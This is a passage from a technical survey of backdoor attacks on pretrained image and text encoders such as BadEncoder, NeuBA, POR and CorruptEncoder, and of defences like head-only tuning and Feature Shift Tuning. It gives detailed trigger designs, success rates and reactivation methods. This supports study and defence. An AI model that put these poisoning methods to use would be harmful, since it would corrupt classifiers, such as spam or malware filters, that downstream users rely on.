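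CLIP also allows a more extreme test, in which the user trains no head. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and CLIP's text encoder turns it into a feature vector. An image gets the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's own vector. On traffic signs, this classifier was right only 29.83% of the time, yet the ASR was 99.82%, against a baseline of 1.96%. Yao and colleagues' lemma ties the attack's success to the classifier's overall accuracy, but here the attack almost always succeeded against an inaccurate classifier. The attack only needs the classifier to label the small region around the reference input correctly.

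The shadow images can be quite unlike the encoder's pretraining data. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food to attack the CIFAR-10 encoder, the ASR was 98.15% on everyday objects, 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers. To attack traffic signs through the CIFAR-10 encoder, they needed a square trigger of 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the image, but 3 by 3 was enough with the STL10 encoder.

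One encoder can carry several backdoors, so an attacker could publish a single encoder and target several kinds of user. Jia and colleagues planted three triggers, each for a different class of everyday object. The triggers were squares of different colours in different places, and each had an ASR above 99.7%. They also planted one trigger for each of three tasks in a single encoder. The ASR was 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on both house numbers and everyday objects.

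Jia and colleagues also adapted the Latent Backdoor to their encoders. With the same single reference input and up to half the test images from the other classes, its ASR never exceeded 24.16%. Yao and colleagues had reported 46.6% to 92.4% with one target image. Their attack was designed for networks pretrained as classifiers, so Jia and colleagues first had to build a classifier on top of the encoder. The low figures probably reflect that mismatch more than a flaw in the original attack.

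### A trigger that people can't see

A white square in the corner of a photograph is easy to spot. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes INACTIVE, an attack whose trigger is instead a faint change of colour across the whole image.

*BadEncoder* works poorly if its trigger is simply replaced with a subtle one. Contrastive pretraining randomly alters images, including their colours, so the encoder learns to ignore the kind of change that would make a discreet trigger. When Zhang and colleagues used two Instagram-style colour filters as triggers, the attack success rates averaged 25.90% and 21.46%. They also prove that if an encoder ignored its pretraining alterations perfectly, none of those alterations could serve as a trigger.

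INACTIVE gets around this by training a second network to produce the trigger. One loss pushes the colours of triggered images away from those of the randomly altered copies, another keeps triggered images close to the originals, and a third pulls their features towards those of the reference input. The attacker trains the encoder at the same time, using *BadEncoder*'s three losses. Over six combinations of encoder and task, the ASR averaged 99.09%, and clean accuracy averaged 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for clean encoders. Five people who tried to tell triggered images from clean ones were wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

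The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports a test on CLIP's features, with a new head for classifying house numbers. The attack success rate was 99.95%, almost the same as the 99.99% for *BadEncoder*'s white square. Clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.98%, slightly more than with the square.

The supplement also includes a direct measure of how closely triggered features imitate the reference features. This is the KL divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical. During the attacker's training, it fell from 0.5034 after 10 passes through the data to 0.0017 after 100, while the divergence between clean and triggered features grew from 12.8 to 19.0.

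*BadEncoder* remains a common test case. In 2026, *BackdoorIDS* tested a detection method on it, again with a classifier trained on clean images of house numbers and "one" as the target class.

### When the head misclassifies the reference input

The attacker cannot check how the user's head will label the reference input. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues assumed that the head would label it correctly, so the ASRs in the table above are for attacks where it does. They then tried three pictures of trucks from the internet as reference inputs, with the CIFAR-10 encoder and a head for everyday objects.

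| Reference input | Label from the user's head | ASR for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| First truck | Correct | 99.73% |
| Second truck | Wrong | 11.64% |
| Third truck | Wrong | 0.23% |
| All three together | At least one correct | 99.24% |

The attack using the third truck failed even though the encoder still responded to the trigger. About a tenth of the test images are trucks, and a clean encoder gave a baseline of 10.38%, so an ASR of 0.23% means that nearly all the real trucks were misclassified when they carried the trigger. The head was presumably giving triggered images whatever wrong label it gave the third truck. The second truck's 11.64% is harder to interpret because it is so close to the baseline.

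Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the head classifies at least one reference input correctly. Their evidence is weak, since it comes from a single set of three truck images. L₀ averages over all the reference inputs, so it isn't obvious why the triggered features should end up closest to those of the input that the head classifies correctly. Still, using several references takes little extra work, and an attacker could also train a few practice heads on public data and discard any reference image that those heads misclassify.

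*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence from an attack on linear heads. The attacker cannot train the encoder and can only slip images into its pretraining data. In the attack, CorruptEncoder, each poisoned image shows an object from the target class and the trigger side by side on an unrelated background. The attack exploits the random cropping in contrastive pretraining, because when one crop of an image contains the object and the other contains the trigger, the encoder learns to associate them.

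With three reference images and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, CorruptEncoder reached ASRs of 96.2%, 89.9%, 89% and 72.1% on four tasks, all with linear heads. The lowest was for recognising cat and dog breeds, where a head can easily confuse the reference dog with another breed. Zhang and colleagues then replaced some poisoned images with ones that paired a reference image with another picture of the same breed, to move the reference features towards the centre of their class. The ASR rose from 72.1% to 79.7% with one extra picture, 93.6% with five and 97.9% with ten. The number of poisoned images stayed the same, so the better placement of the reference features probably explains the gain.

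### When the user has no such class

The attacker also has to guess which classes the user will have, but may not need to know the exact task, because one class can appear in many tasks. When CorruptEncoder targeted the African hunting dog, its attack success rate was about 90% on each of three tasks that included that breed.

Yao and colleagues describe the backdoor as dormant when the user's classifier lacks the target class, but they didn't measure what the trigger does then. Jia and colleagues trained heads for tasks other than the one under attack, but reported only those heads' accuracy on clean inputs.

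Calling the backdoor "dormant" probably understates the risk. Suppose the sign company has no class for priority signs. Its head must still give the attacker's reference input some label, and it will probably give triggered images the same one, as apparently happened with the third truck. The attacker can no longer choose the label, but the company's classifier may still fail on every sign that carries the trigger.

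A broader class would suit the attacker better. If a user's task has a "vehicle" class but no "truck" class, a trigger built from a picture of a truck should produce the label "vehicle".

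## Which label the trigger reaches when the attacker cannot name the class

An attacker who uses a reference input has to guess at least one class that the user will have. Another family of attacks avoids this guess by tying the trigger to a fixed feature vector that represents no class. The user's head assigns a label to every feature vector, including this one, and the attacker finds out afterwards which label it is.

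### Tying a trigger to a fixed vector

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, called their version NeuBA, for "neuron-level backdoor attack". The attacker picks a vector v for each trigger and trains the encoder on two losses at once:

L = L_PT + L_BD

L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean inputs, which keeps the encoder useful. L_BD is the squared distance between v and the encoder's output for an input with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers in each encoder, using rare symbols such as ≈ and ⊗ for text and chessboard patches of 4 by 4 pixels for images. They chose rare patterns so that the user's training data would be unlikely to contain them.

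Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, developed a similar attack and called the fixed vector a "predefined output representation", or POR. They attacked BERT, a text encoder from Google. BERT produces one feature vector for each word or word fragment and one for a special marker at the start of the text, which is the vector that text classifiers usually read. Write T₀ for the marker's vector, T_i for the others, and R_i for the outputs of an untouched copy of BERT. On clean text, the attacker minimises the squared distance between every T_i and R_i, including the marker's. On text with the trigger, the loss is

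L = Σ_{i≠0} MSE(T_i, R_i) + MSE(T₀, V)

where MSE is the mean squared error and V is the fixed vector. Only the marker's output moves to V, while the rest of the text keeps its normal features.

Suppose an email provider trains a spam filter on this encoder. Every email with the trigger gets whichever label the filter's head assigns to V. If that label is "not spam", a spammer can use the trigger to get junk through. If it is "spam", the trigger can't do that, but it could block someone else's mail.

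### Why attackers plant several triggers

One trigger reaches one label, and it may be the wrong one. Shen and colleagues therefore proposed giving a second trigger the opposite vector, −V. For a linear head with two classes, let u be the difference between the classes' weights and β the difference between their offsets. The head compares the two classes using

u · V + β for the first trigger, and −u · V + β for the second

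These have opposite signs whenever |u · V| is greater than |β|. The pair then covers both labels, regardless of which member produces which, and the attacker doesn't need to know the weights. This is not guaranteed for a head with several layers.

With more classes, one pair of vectors isn't enough, so Shen and colleagues tried two ways of spreading the vectors out. POR-1 splits the vector into eight blocks. The first trigger has −1 everywhere, and each later trigger changes one more block to +1, which makes nine triggers. POR-2 uses three blocks and all eight combinations of signs. Neighbouring vectors in POR-1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75, while any two vectors in POR-2 have a similarity of at most 0.33, so neighbours in POR-1 should share a label more often.

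Label coverage is the share of the user's classes that at least one trigger reaches. Shen and colleagues averaged it over ten repetitions. For comparison, the table gives in brackets the average coverage if each of n triggers landed on one of C classes at random, which is 1 − (1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

| Text classification task | Classes | POR-1, nine triggers | POR-2, eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% (92%) | 95% (90%) |
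| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% (92%) | 90% (90%) |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% (65%) | 67.8% (61%) |

POR-2 clearly beats POR-1, but it does only about as well as chance. POR-1 does worse than chance, as one would expect if neighbouring vectors often share a label. Roughly doubling the number of triggers on the YouTube task raised coverage to 58% for POR-1, compared with about 86% by chance, and to 82% for POR-2, compared with about 85% by chance.

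### Learning the vectors instead of fixing them

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, let training choose the vectors. They put clean texts in one group and the texts with each trigger in a group of their own, so n triggers make n + 1 groups. A contrastive loss then pulls each group together and pushes the groups apart:

L_p = − average over i and p of log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

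Here z_i is the feature vector of text i, p is another text from the same group, a runs over all the other texts, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. A second loss keeps the features of clean texts close to those a clean encoder gives them. In a variant called UOR-G, the attacker also searches a list of rare words for the triggers that separate best.

Du and colleagues counted a label as covered only if some trigger reached it with an ASR of at least 90%. They used 6 triggers for the first three tasks below and 15 for the other two.

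| Task | Classes | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Yelp | 5 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Yahoo | 10 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 79% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0% | 21% | 21% | 50% | 64% | 67% |

The learned vectors reach more labels than the fixed ones on every task. UOR-G is again near the chance figure, which is a better result than it seems because the chance calculation assumes that every trigger always works. An attacker who needs one particular label out of 14 would still fail about a third of the time.

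NeuBA's results here are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested only tasks with two classes. They reported ASRs of 100% for "positive" and 93% for "negative" on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Du and colleagues trained their own version of NeuBA, which averaged only 7% over the two labels on the same task, so their reproduction may have been poor. The ASR also depends on which triggers are counted. Zhang and colleagues reported the best trigger for each label, whereas Shen and colleagues averaged over all six triggers of a NeuBA model that Zhang's group had published. One of the six had an ASR of 98.7%, but the average was 31.0%.

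Extra triggers don't help an attacker if they all produce the same label. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an image network with batch normalisation, all six triggers led to "organic" in a task that sorted waste into organic and recyclable, so none could force the label "recyclable". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, plotted NeuBA's vectors next to the features of CIFAR-10 images and found that none fell among the features of dog images. They call such attacks only partially task-agnostic, and returned to using reference images for their own attack. A two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional features is weak evidence about a head's boundaries, but the coverage figures support the same conclusion.

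In all these coverage tests, the user fine-tuned the whole encoder. If the encoder were frozen, coverage would depend only on the head's decision boundaries, so it could be higher or lower than in the tables.

### Finding out the label afterwards

The attacker can learn which label a trigger reaches by querying the finished system. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who publishes an encoder advertised for spam detection, waits for a provider to adopt it, then queries the provider's filter and picks a trigger that gets email through. In the paper's setting, whoever adopts the encoder keeps its weights frozen and trains a head and a small set of prompt vectors.

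Zhang and colleagues found each trigger's label by giving the classifier the trigger with no other text. Du and colleagues noticed that this sometimes gives the wrong label, because a trigger on its own can have different features from a normal text that contains it, so they inserted each trigger into many texts and took the most common label. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) does much the same with triggers that are sentence structures instead of odd words.

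Du and colleagues used the user's own validation data for this step. A real attacker would have to write the test messages, but wouldn't need many. Testing six triggers on ten emails takes 60 messages, plus the ten originals to show what the filter does without a trigger. Seeing the output is harder. Anyone can open an email account and check which messages arrive, but few outsiders can see what a company's internal classifier decided.

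An attacker might also not be limited to a fixed set of triggers. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor whose target the attacker can set on demand, even after the victim has deployed the system.

### Why the label can change

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with five random seeds and found that the label a trigger produced varied from seed to seed, although its ASR was usually close to 100%. The 93% for "negative" film reviews is an average over those seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Four seeds near 100% and one near 66% would give those figures, so an attacker would occasionally lack a reliable trigger for one of the labels.

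With a frozen encoder and a linear head, the seed matters because it sets the initial weights, which determine how the head responds to any part of the triggered features outside the span of the clean features. A vector of 768 entries, each +1 or −1, has a length of about 27.7. If it lay wholly outside the span, PyTorch's default initial weights would typically separate the scores of two classes by about 0.8. That gap is small, but only the offsets would also affect the scores, so the seed could easily decide the label.

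The part of the vector inside the span depends on the training data instead. A provider that retrains its spam filter on last month's email moves the boundaries, and a vector close to one of them may end up on the other side. Cheng and colleagues found that texts carrying POR triggers tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. Rejecting uncertain inputs cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 10%. By contrast, an attacker who uses a good reference input puts the triggered features well inside a class, where small changes to the head don't change the label.

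In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in a network's code rather than its weights, then fine-tuned the network on Belgian traffic signs. The trigger kept forcing a single class, but that class changed from time to time within a single training run. An attacker who has worked out the label would therefore have to check it again after each update.

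### Replacing the head of a backdoored classifier

The same uncertainty arises when an attacker backdoors an ordinary classifier and the user replaces its head, because the new head lacks the label that the attacker tied to the trigger. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the attacker expects triggered images to fall into one arbitrary class. They tested this by fine-tuning the whole network, so their results don't establish what happens when the user trains only the new head.

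A simple model shows when one class is likely. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector δ to the features of every image. A linear head's scores then become

score_c(x′) = score_c(x) + w_c · δ

so each class gains a fixed amount. Say the gains are 3 for "yield", 2 for "stop" and 0 for "priority", and take two clean photographs of priority signs.

| Photograph | Priority | Stop | Yield | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
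| First, clean | 5 | 4 | 1 | Priority |
| First, with trigger | 5 | 6 | 4 | Stop |
| Second, clean | 5 | 1 | 4 | Priority |
| Second, with trigger | 5 | 3 | 7 | Yield |

The errors scatter because each photograph moves to a class it was already close to. If δ were ten times as large, the gains would be 30, 20 and 0, and the classifier would label both photographs "yield". A strong response to the trigger therefore tends to move inputs to a single label, while a weak one tends to cause scattered errors or none.

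Accuracy alone can't show whether wrong answers went to one class or several, so the modest drop that Gu and colleagues measured on Swedish signs may not mean the response was weak.

### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* that their triggers can either control a model's predictions completely or severely reduce its performance. Control can mean that the trigger produces the label the attacker chose in advance, or that it consistently produces one the attacker didn't choose. Reduced performance means only that the classifier makes more mistakes.

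Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and a classifier labels every clean image correctly. The attacker wants the classifier to label images containing the trigger as "truck".

| Labels after adding the trigger | ASR for "truck" | Share with the most common label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| All "truck" | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| All "ship" | 0% | 100% | 10% |
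| Spread evenly at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The ASR for "truck" is the right measure if the attacker fixed that target before the user trained the head. But it is the same for a harmless trigger as for one that ruins the classifier, and it is lowest when the classifier labels every triggered image "ship". A reader who looked only at this column would conclude the attack had failed in three of the four cases.

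Sha and colleagues may have run into this problem. They put a *BadEncoder* backdoor in an encoder pretrained on STL10, froze the encoder and trained a new head for CIFAR-10. The ASR was 0.2%, which they took as a sign that the attack is unstable. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a trigger with no effect should have given an ASR of about 10% if the test included images of the target class. The much lower result suggests that the trigger moved images to some other class, as apparently happened with the third truck in the original *BadEncoder* tests. The classifier may therefore have been wrong about most triggered images.

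When a trigger consistently produces a label that the attacker did not choose, the tester has to find that label on one set of inputs and measure the ASR for it on another. Du and colleagues report two averages. T-ASR is the average over triggers. L-ASR is the average over labels, using the best trigger for each label and counting zero for a label that no trigger reaches. On a two-class task of detecting toxic tweets, UOR had a T-ASR of 99.3% but an L-ASR of 50%, because all three of its triggers produced the same label. UOR-G had a lower T-ASR, 75.2%, but its L-ASR was 99.98%, which would make it far more useful to an attacker who needs a particular label.

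These measures need a baseline as much as the ordinary ASR does. On a hate-speech task, Du and colleagues measured a T-ASR of 76.4% for a clean encoder. Its classifier presumably labelled most hateful texts as harmless with or without the trigger, so the trigger appeared to succeed even though it had no effect. On the film reviews, the clean encoder's T-ASR was only 9.6%.

When the attacker only wants mistakes, the measure is the drop in accuracy. Bober-Irizar and colleagues divide accuracy on clean images by accuracy on triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered a clean network's accuracy from 81.4% to 77.8%, a ratio of 1.05, and their backdoored network's accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, a ratio of 8.02. As the last two rows of the table show, a single constant label and random guessing both give 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, so a tester has to count the predicted labels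 to tell them apart.

The share of triggered inputs that the classifier gets wrong is a poor measure of how much the trigger lowers accuracy, because it includes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. When Jin and colleagues tested NeuBA on tissue images with a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, the classifier got 15.66% of triggered images wrong. It also got 15.61% of clean images wrong, so the trigger raised the error rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

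## When training the head does stop the attack

An attack on a frozen encoder can fail because the user's head misclassifies the reference input, as happened with two of the three trucks. In other experiments, the attack failed even though the user's classifier included the target class and recognised it well. In those cases, either the head gave the triggered features some other label, or the encoder had barely learned to respond to the trigger.

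### Tuning the old head on clean images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested whether a user could remove a backdoor by training only the head. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They then tuned each classifier on 1,000 held-out clean images.

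The experiments covered four attacks. The BadNets attack stamps a checkerboard patch in a corner, Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image, and SSBA gives each image its own invisible pattern. All three relabel the altered images as the target class. The Label-Consistent attack alters only images that already belong to that class, so their labels stay correct. Since the target class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, this attack's poisoning rate can't exceed 10%.

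At poisoning rates of 10% and above, tuning the head cut the ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. It did better than tuning the whole network on both measures. At a 5% poisoning rate, it worked only against the Label-Consistent attack, and at 1% and 0.5% it didn't work against any of them. The table gives averages over the four attacks at those two rates.

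| What Min and colleagues trained | Head at the start | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Head only | Old | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Whole network | Old | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Whole network | New, random | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Encoder only | New, random, then frozen | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Tuning the head left the attack success rate at 100% in the three cases where it started there and raised it slightly in the other five. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern with two larger networks and on the German traffic signs.

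These users kept the original task, unlike a company adapting an encoder to a new one. The ten labels stayed the same, so the trigger could still produce the target label. The head also started from the weights it had learned on poisoned data. It already classified clean images well, so training on them would change it little. None of the rows covers a new head trained on a frozen encoder, which is the traffic-sign company's setup.

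### Separate and mixed features

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate by where the triggered features lie. When they plotted the features of the Blended attack in two dimensions, the triggered images formed a separate cluster from the clean images of the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, but were mixed in with them at 1%. When the two are mixed, a head that recognises the target class will usually give triggered images that label too, as with *BadEncoder*.

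The result at high rates is harder to explain. If triggered images form a separate cluster, a head can give them a different label, but the clean images contain no example that would teach it to. If the cluster differed from clean images only in directions that clean features never use, gradient descent would not change the old head's weights in those directions, and the attack would survive. Presumably the cluster lies partly in directions that clean features do use. Min and colleagues tuned the head with learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the whole network, and such large steps may have moved the boundaries far enough to change the cluster's label.

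The share of the target class that carries the trigger may matter more than the share of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class. At a rate of 10%, an attack that changes labels adds 5,000 altered images to the target class, so about half of the images with that label carry the trigger. The Label-Consistent attack reaches half at 5%, because it alters 2,500 of the target class's own 5,000 images. These rates, 10% for label-changing attacks and 5% for Label-Consistent, are the lowest at which tuning the head worked. It failed against the label-changing attacks at 5%, where about a third of the images with the target label carried the trigger.

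This can't be the whole explanation. The German traffic-sign dataset averages about 900 images per class, so a poisoning rate of 5% would add roughly 2,000 triggered images to a class of that size. Tuning the head still failed at low poisoning rates on this dataset.

### Moving the features away from the target class

If mixed features are the problem, the user has to change the encoder. The last row of the table shows one way. Min and colleagues gave the network a new random head, froze it, and trained only the encoder. Training therefore had to move the features of clean images to where the random head would classify them correctly. The training data included no triggered images, so nothing kept their features close to those of the target class.

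This lowers clean accuracy, because a random head is a poor fit for the features. Feature Shift Tuning, the method that Min and colleagues propose, trains both parts but pushes the head away from its old weights. Write w for the head's weights and w_old for those of the backdoored head. The user minimises

average classification loss + α (w · w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

The dot product is largest when the new head equals the old one, so minimising it makes the two heads differ. Without the fixed length, training could keep reducing the dot product by making w larger and larger in the opposite direction.

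Feature Shift Tuning reduced the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. With 50 clean images, it still kept the overall ASR below 2%. On traffic signs, its average ASR was 0.4%, whereas training only the encoder under a random head left the ASR at 43.9%.

Someone who downloads only an encoder can't apply this method directly, because it needs the weights of the old head. *BadEncoder* doesn't produce such a head.

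### Malware classifiers

In *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wants a classifier to label malware as "benign". The network has three hidden layers and takes a list of a program's properties as input. Nguyen and colleagues treated its final layer as the head and tuned it on clean data equal to 10% of the training set.

On EMBER, one of the two datasets, which covers Windows programs, the attack success rate (ASR) after tuning the head was between 99.4% and 99.8% at every poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5%. But the attacker had chosen trigger properties that already suggest a harmless program, and even a clean network had an ASR of 70.2%. Completely removing the backdoor might therefore still have left a high ASR.

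The results on AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, are easier to interpret because a clean network's ASR was only 0.01%. The trigger in AndroZoo protects a single malware family.

| Poisoning rate | ASR before tuning | Head only | Feature Shift Tuning | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
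| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

PBP, their own method, looks for the weights most involved in reproducing the backdoored network's activations. It then reverses the training updates to those weights in every second round. This changes the whole network, and it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Smaller tuning sets didn't make head-only training more effective. With half as much clean data, the lowest ASR after tuning the head was 82.4%, down from 85.4%. Nguyen and colleagues list one much lower figure, 30.0%, for a tuning set of 1%, but it is probably a misprint, since the ASR and clean accuracy exactly match those listed for another method.

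These results don't necessarily contradict the success that Min and colleagues had at high poisoning rates, because Nguyen and colleagues never poisoned more than 5% of the training data. The closest counterpart to the two malware attacks is the Label-Consistent attack, which also leaves the labels correct and puts the trigger only on examples of the target class. Poisoning 5% of the data in this way affects half of the target class on CIFAR-10, but only a tenth on EMBER, where half the programs are benign, and about a twentieth on AndroZoo, where nine in ten apps are benign. The malware experiments therefore don't show whether tuning the head would work against heavier poisoning.

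The two groups disagree about Feature Shift Tuning. It nearly eliminated backdoors in image classifiers at rates as low as 0.5%, but failed on AndroZoo at 1% and below and on EMBER at every rate.

### Fresh heads on a shared encoder

Some evidence about fresh heads comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, train one network together without pooling their data. In a variant called FedRep, the clients share only the encoder, and each trains its own linear head on its own data. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes tests on CIFAR-10 in which one of 100 clients was malicious. In three of the four attacks, that client put the trigger on half of its images.

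When the clients shared the whole network, the Blended attack's success rate exceeded 90%. With FedRep, it stayed below 20%, and the other attacks' success rates stayed below 10%, which is about chance level with ten classes.

The shared encoder had still learned the trigger, since most triggered images formed a single cluster when plotted. The honest clients had trained their heads only on clean images, which contained nothing to link that cluster to the target label. The malicious client's own head presumably did link them, so the attack could work with one head and fail with another on the same encoder.

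If the clients held similar numbers of images, half of one client's images would be about 0.5% of the total. Min and colleagues found that triggered features mixed with the target class at twice that poisoning rate. The poisoning rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether the features separate, and how the encoder is trained probably matters too.

In FedRep, the honest clients also keep updating the encoder, so it isn't quite head-only training. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* proposes a closer match, a defence called Simple-Tuning, in which the user discards the linear head and trains a new one with everything else frozen. The attack success rate fell markedly, but not far enough to remove the risk, and the model could still give triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

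In a test of batch normalisation from the same work, each client kept its own stored means and variances and shared everything else. The Blended attack still reached an ASR of 90% on ResNet-18. Keeping the batch-normalisation layers' trainable scales and offsets private gave much better protection. A user who accidentally updates the stored statistics shouldn't expect that to disable a trigger.

### Encoders that barely learned the trigger

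Sometimes the backdoor has already failed before anyone trains a head. If an attacker only slips images into the pretraining data, the encoder may never learn the trigger properly. That attacker can't check that the backdoor works before the encoder is published, whereas one who edits the encoder's weights can.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, repeated six such attacks under the same conditions. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with four contrastive methods (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam). The target class was "truck" and the poisoning rate was 1%. Four of the attacks showed some effect, and they repeated these on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. They measured the ASR on the classes of the pretraining data, not on a new task.

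| Attack | How it poisons the data | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Pastes a patch on images of the target class | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | Joins a chosen image to one of the target class | About 10% (chance) | Not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | Puts a target object and the trigger on one background | About 10% (chance) | Not tested |
| CTRL | Adds a faint colour pattern to target images | 10% to 98% | Near chance |
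| BLTO | Optimises the trigger against a simulated victim | 91% to 93% | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | Places a triggered image beside a target image | 88% to nearly 100% | 85% to nearly 100% |

CorruptEncoder's failure is surprising because the attack worked well in its original tests. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to the pretraining data. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder are both designed for data that contains no other images of the target class, so that the encoder links the class mainly with the trigger. CIFAR-10 contains many clean images of trucks, which interfere with that link. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't repeat the attacks with the trucks removed. The test may also have been unfair to PoisonedEncoder, which is meant to cause errors on specific images, not on every image with a trigger.

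The pretraining method mattered too. CTRL's attack success rate was 97.9% with SimCLR but only about 10% with MoCo v2. A user who downloaded the MoCo v2 encoder would see the trigger do nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the new head had stopped the attack.

The features can show whether an encoder learned the trigger. Dai and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between images. For CTRL with MoCo v2, the increase was less than 0.01, no more than in some encoders pretrained on other data, so that encoder had apparently learned almost nothing about the trigger. For SSL-Backdoor with SimCLR, the increase was 0.16, compared with at most 0.04 in encoders pretrained on other data. That encoder responded to the trigger, even though the attack seldom produced the label "truck". In such a case, another head could produce a different outcome.

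### Whether the attack can return

A low ASR may show only that the current classifier doesn't act on the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) measured how the neurons most involved in the backdoor responded to triggered images before and after various defences. On its scale, the original backdoored network scores 1 and a clean network scores 0. The defended networks still scored high when their ASR was close to zero. Every layer of a frozen encoder would score exactly 1 on this measure, whatever head the user trained.

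Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily a backdoor comes back after a defence. They trained defended networks for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. Networks defended with Feature Shift Tuning regained an ASR of about 85% on average. Clean networks given the same training kept a low ASR, so the defended ones must have retained something from the original backdoor.

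They traced this to how little the defences had changed the weights. When they blended the weights of a defended network with those of the original backdoored one, the ASR rose above 20% before the original's share of the blend reached 80%, often well before. One exception was a network tuned on real triggered images with correct labels, whose ASR stayed at 2% or less until the original's share passed 80%. On ResNet-18, its ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2% after the extra training.

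These experiments didn't include a defence that trains only the head, but an attack on a frozen encoder should be at least as easy to restore, because the encoder's response to the trigger is unchanged. If the triggered features form a separate cluster, that separation lets one head ignore the trigger, but it should also let another linear head learn a label for the cluster from only a few examples.

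The attacker would need to supply those examples, which the usual assumptions rule out. Those assumptions are less plausible for a spam filter whose provider retrains it every month on messages users have marked as junk or not junk, since a spammer can open accounts and mark messages too.

An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to make slight changes to triggered images, and these changes raised the ASR of defended classifiers by 66 percentage points on average. Changes designed against one defence gave an average ASR of 32.1% on classifiers with other defences. Zhu and colleagues likewise reactivated backdoors by slightly altering the trigger.

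The ASR can even recover during training on clean data alone. In 2023 experiments, Min and colleagues gave traffic-sign classifiers a new random head and trained the encoder, with or without the head. The ASR first fell and then rose again. A user who tests for a known trigger only once, early in training, could therefore miss the later rise.

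## What changes when encoder layers are trained too: images and speech

Training any part of the encoder can change the features it produces for inputs containing the trigger. In some experiments this ended the attack within one pass through the training data, while in others the attack still worked after hundreds of passes. Part of the difference comes from where in the network the attacker made triggered inputs resemble the target, and from the earliest layer the user trains.

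### Training below the attacker's layer

The Latent Backdoor gives the clearest test of depth, because its attacker makes the features of triggered inputs match the target's at one chosen layer. Yao and colleagues chose layer 14 of their 16-layer face model, then varied how many layers the user froze, from none to the first 15.

| First layer the user trains | Can the output of layer 14 change? | ASR |
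|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 100% |
| 15 | No | 100% |
| 13 or earlier | Yes | 0% |

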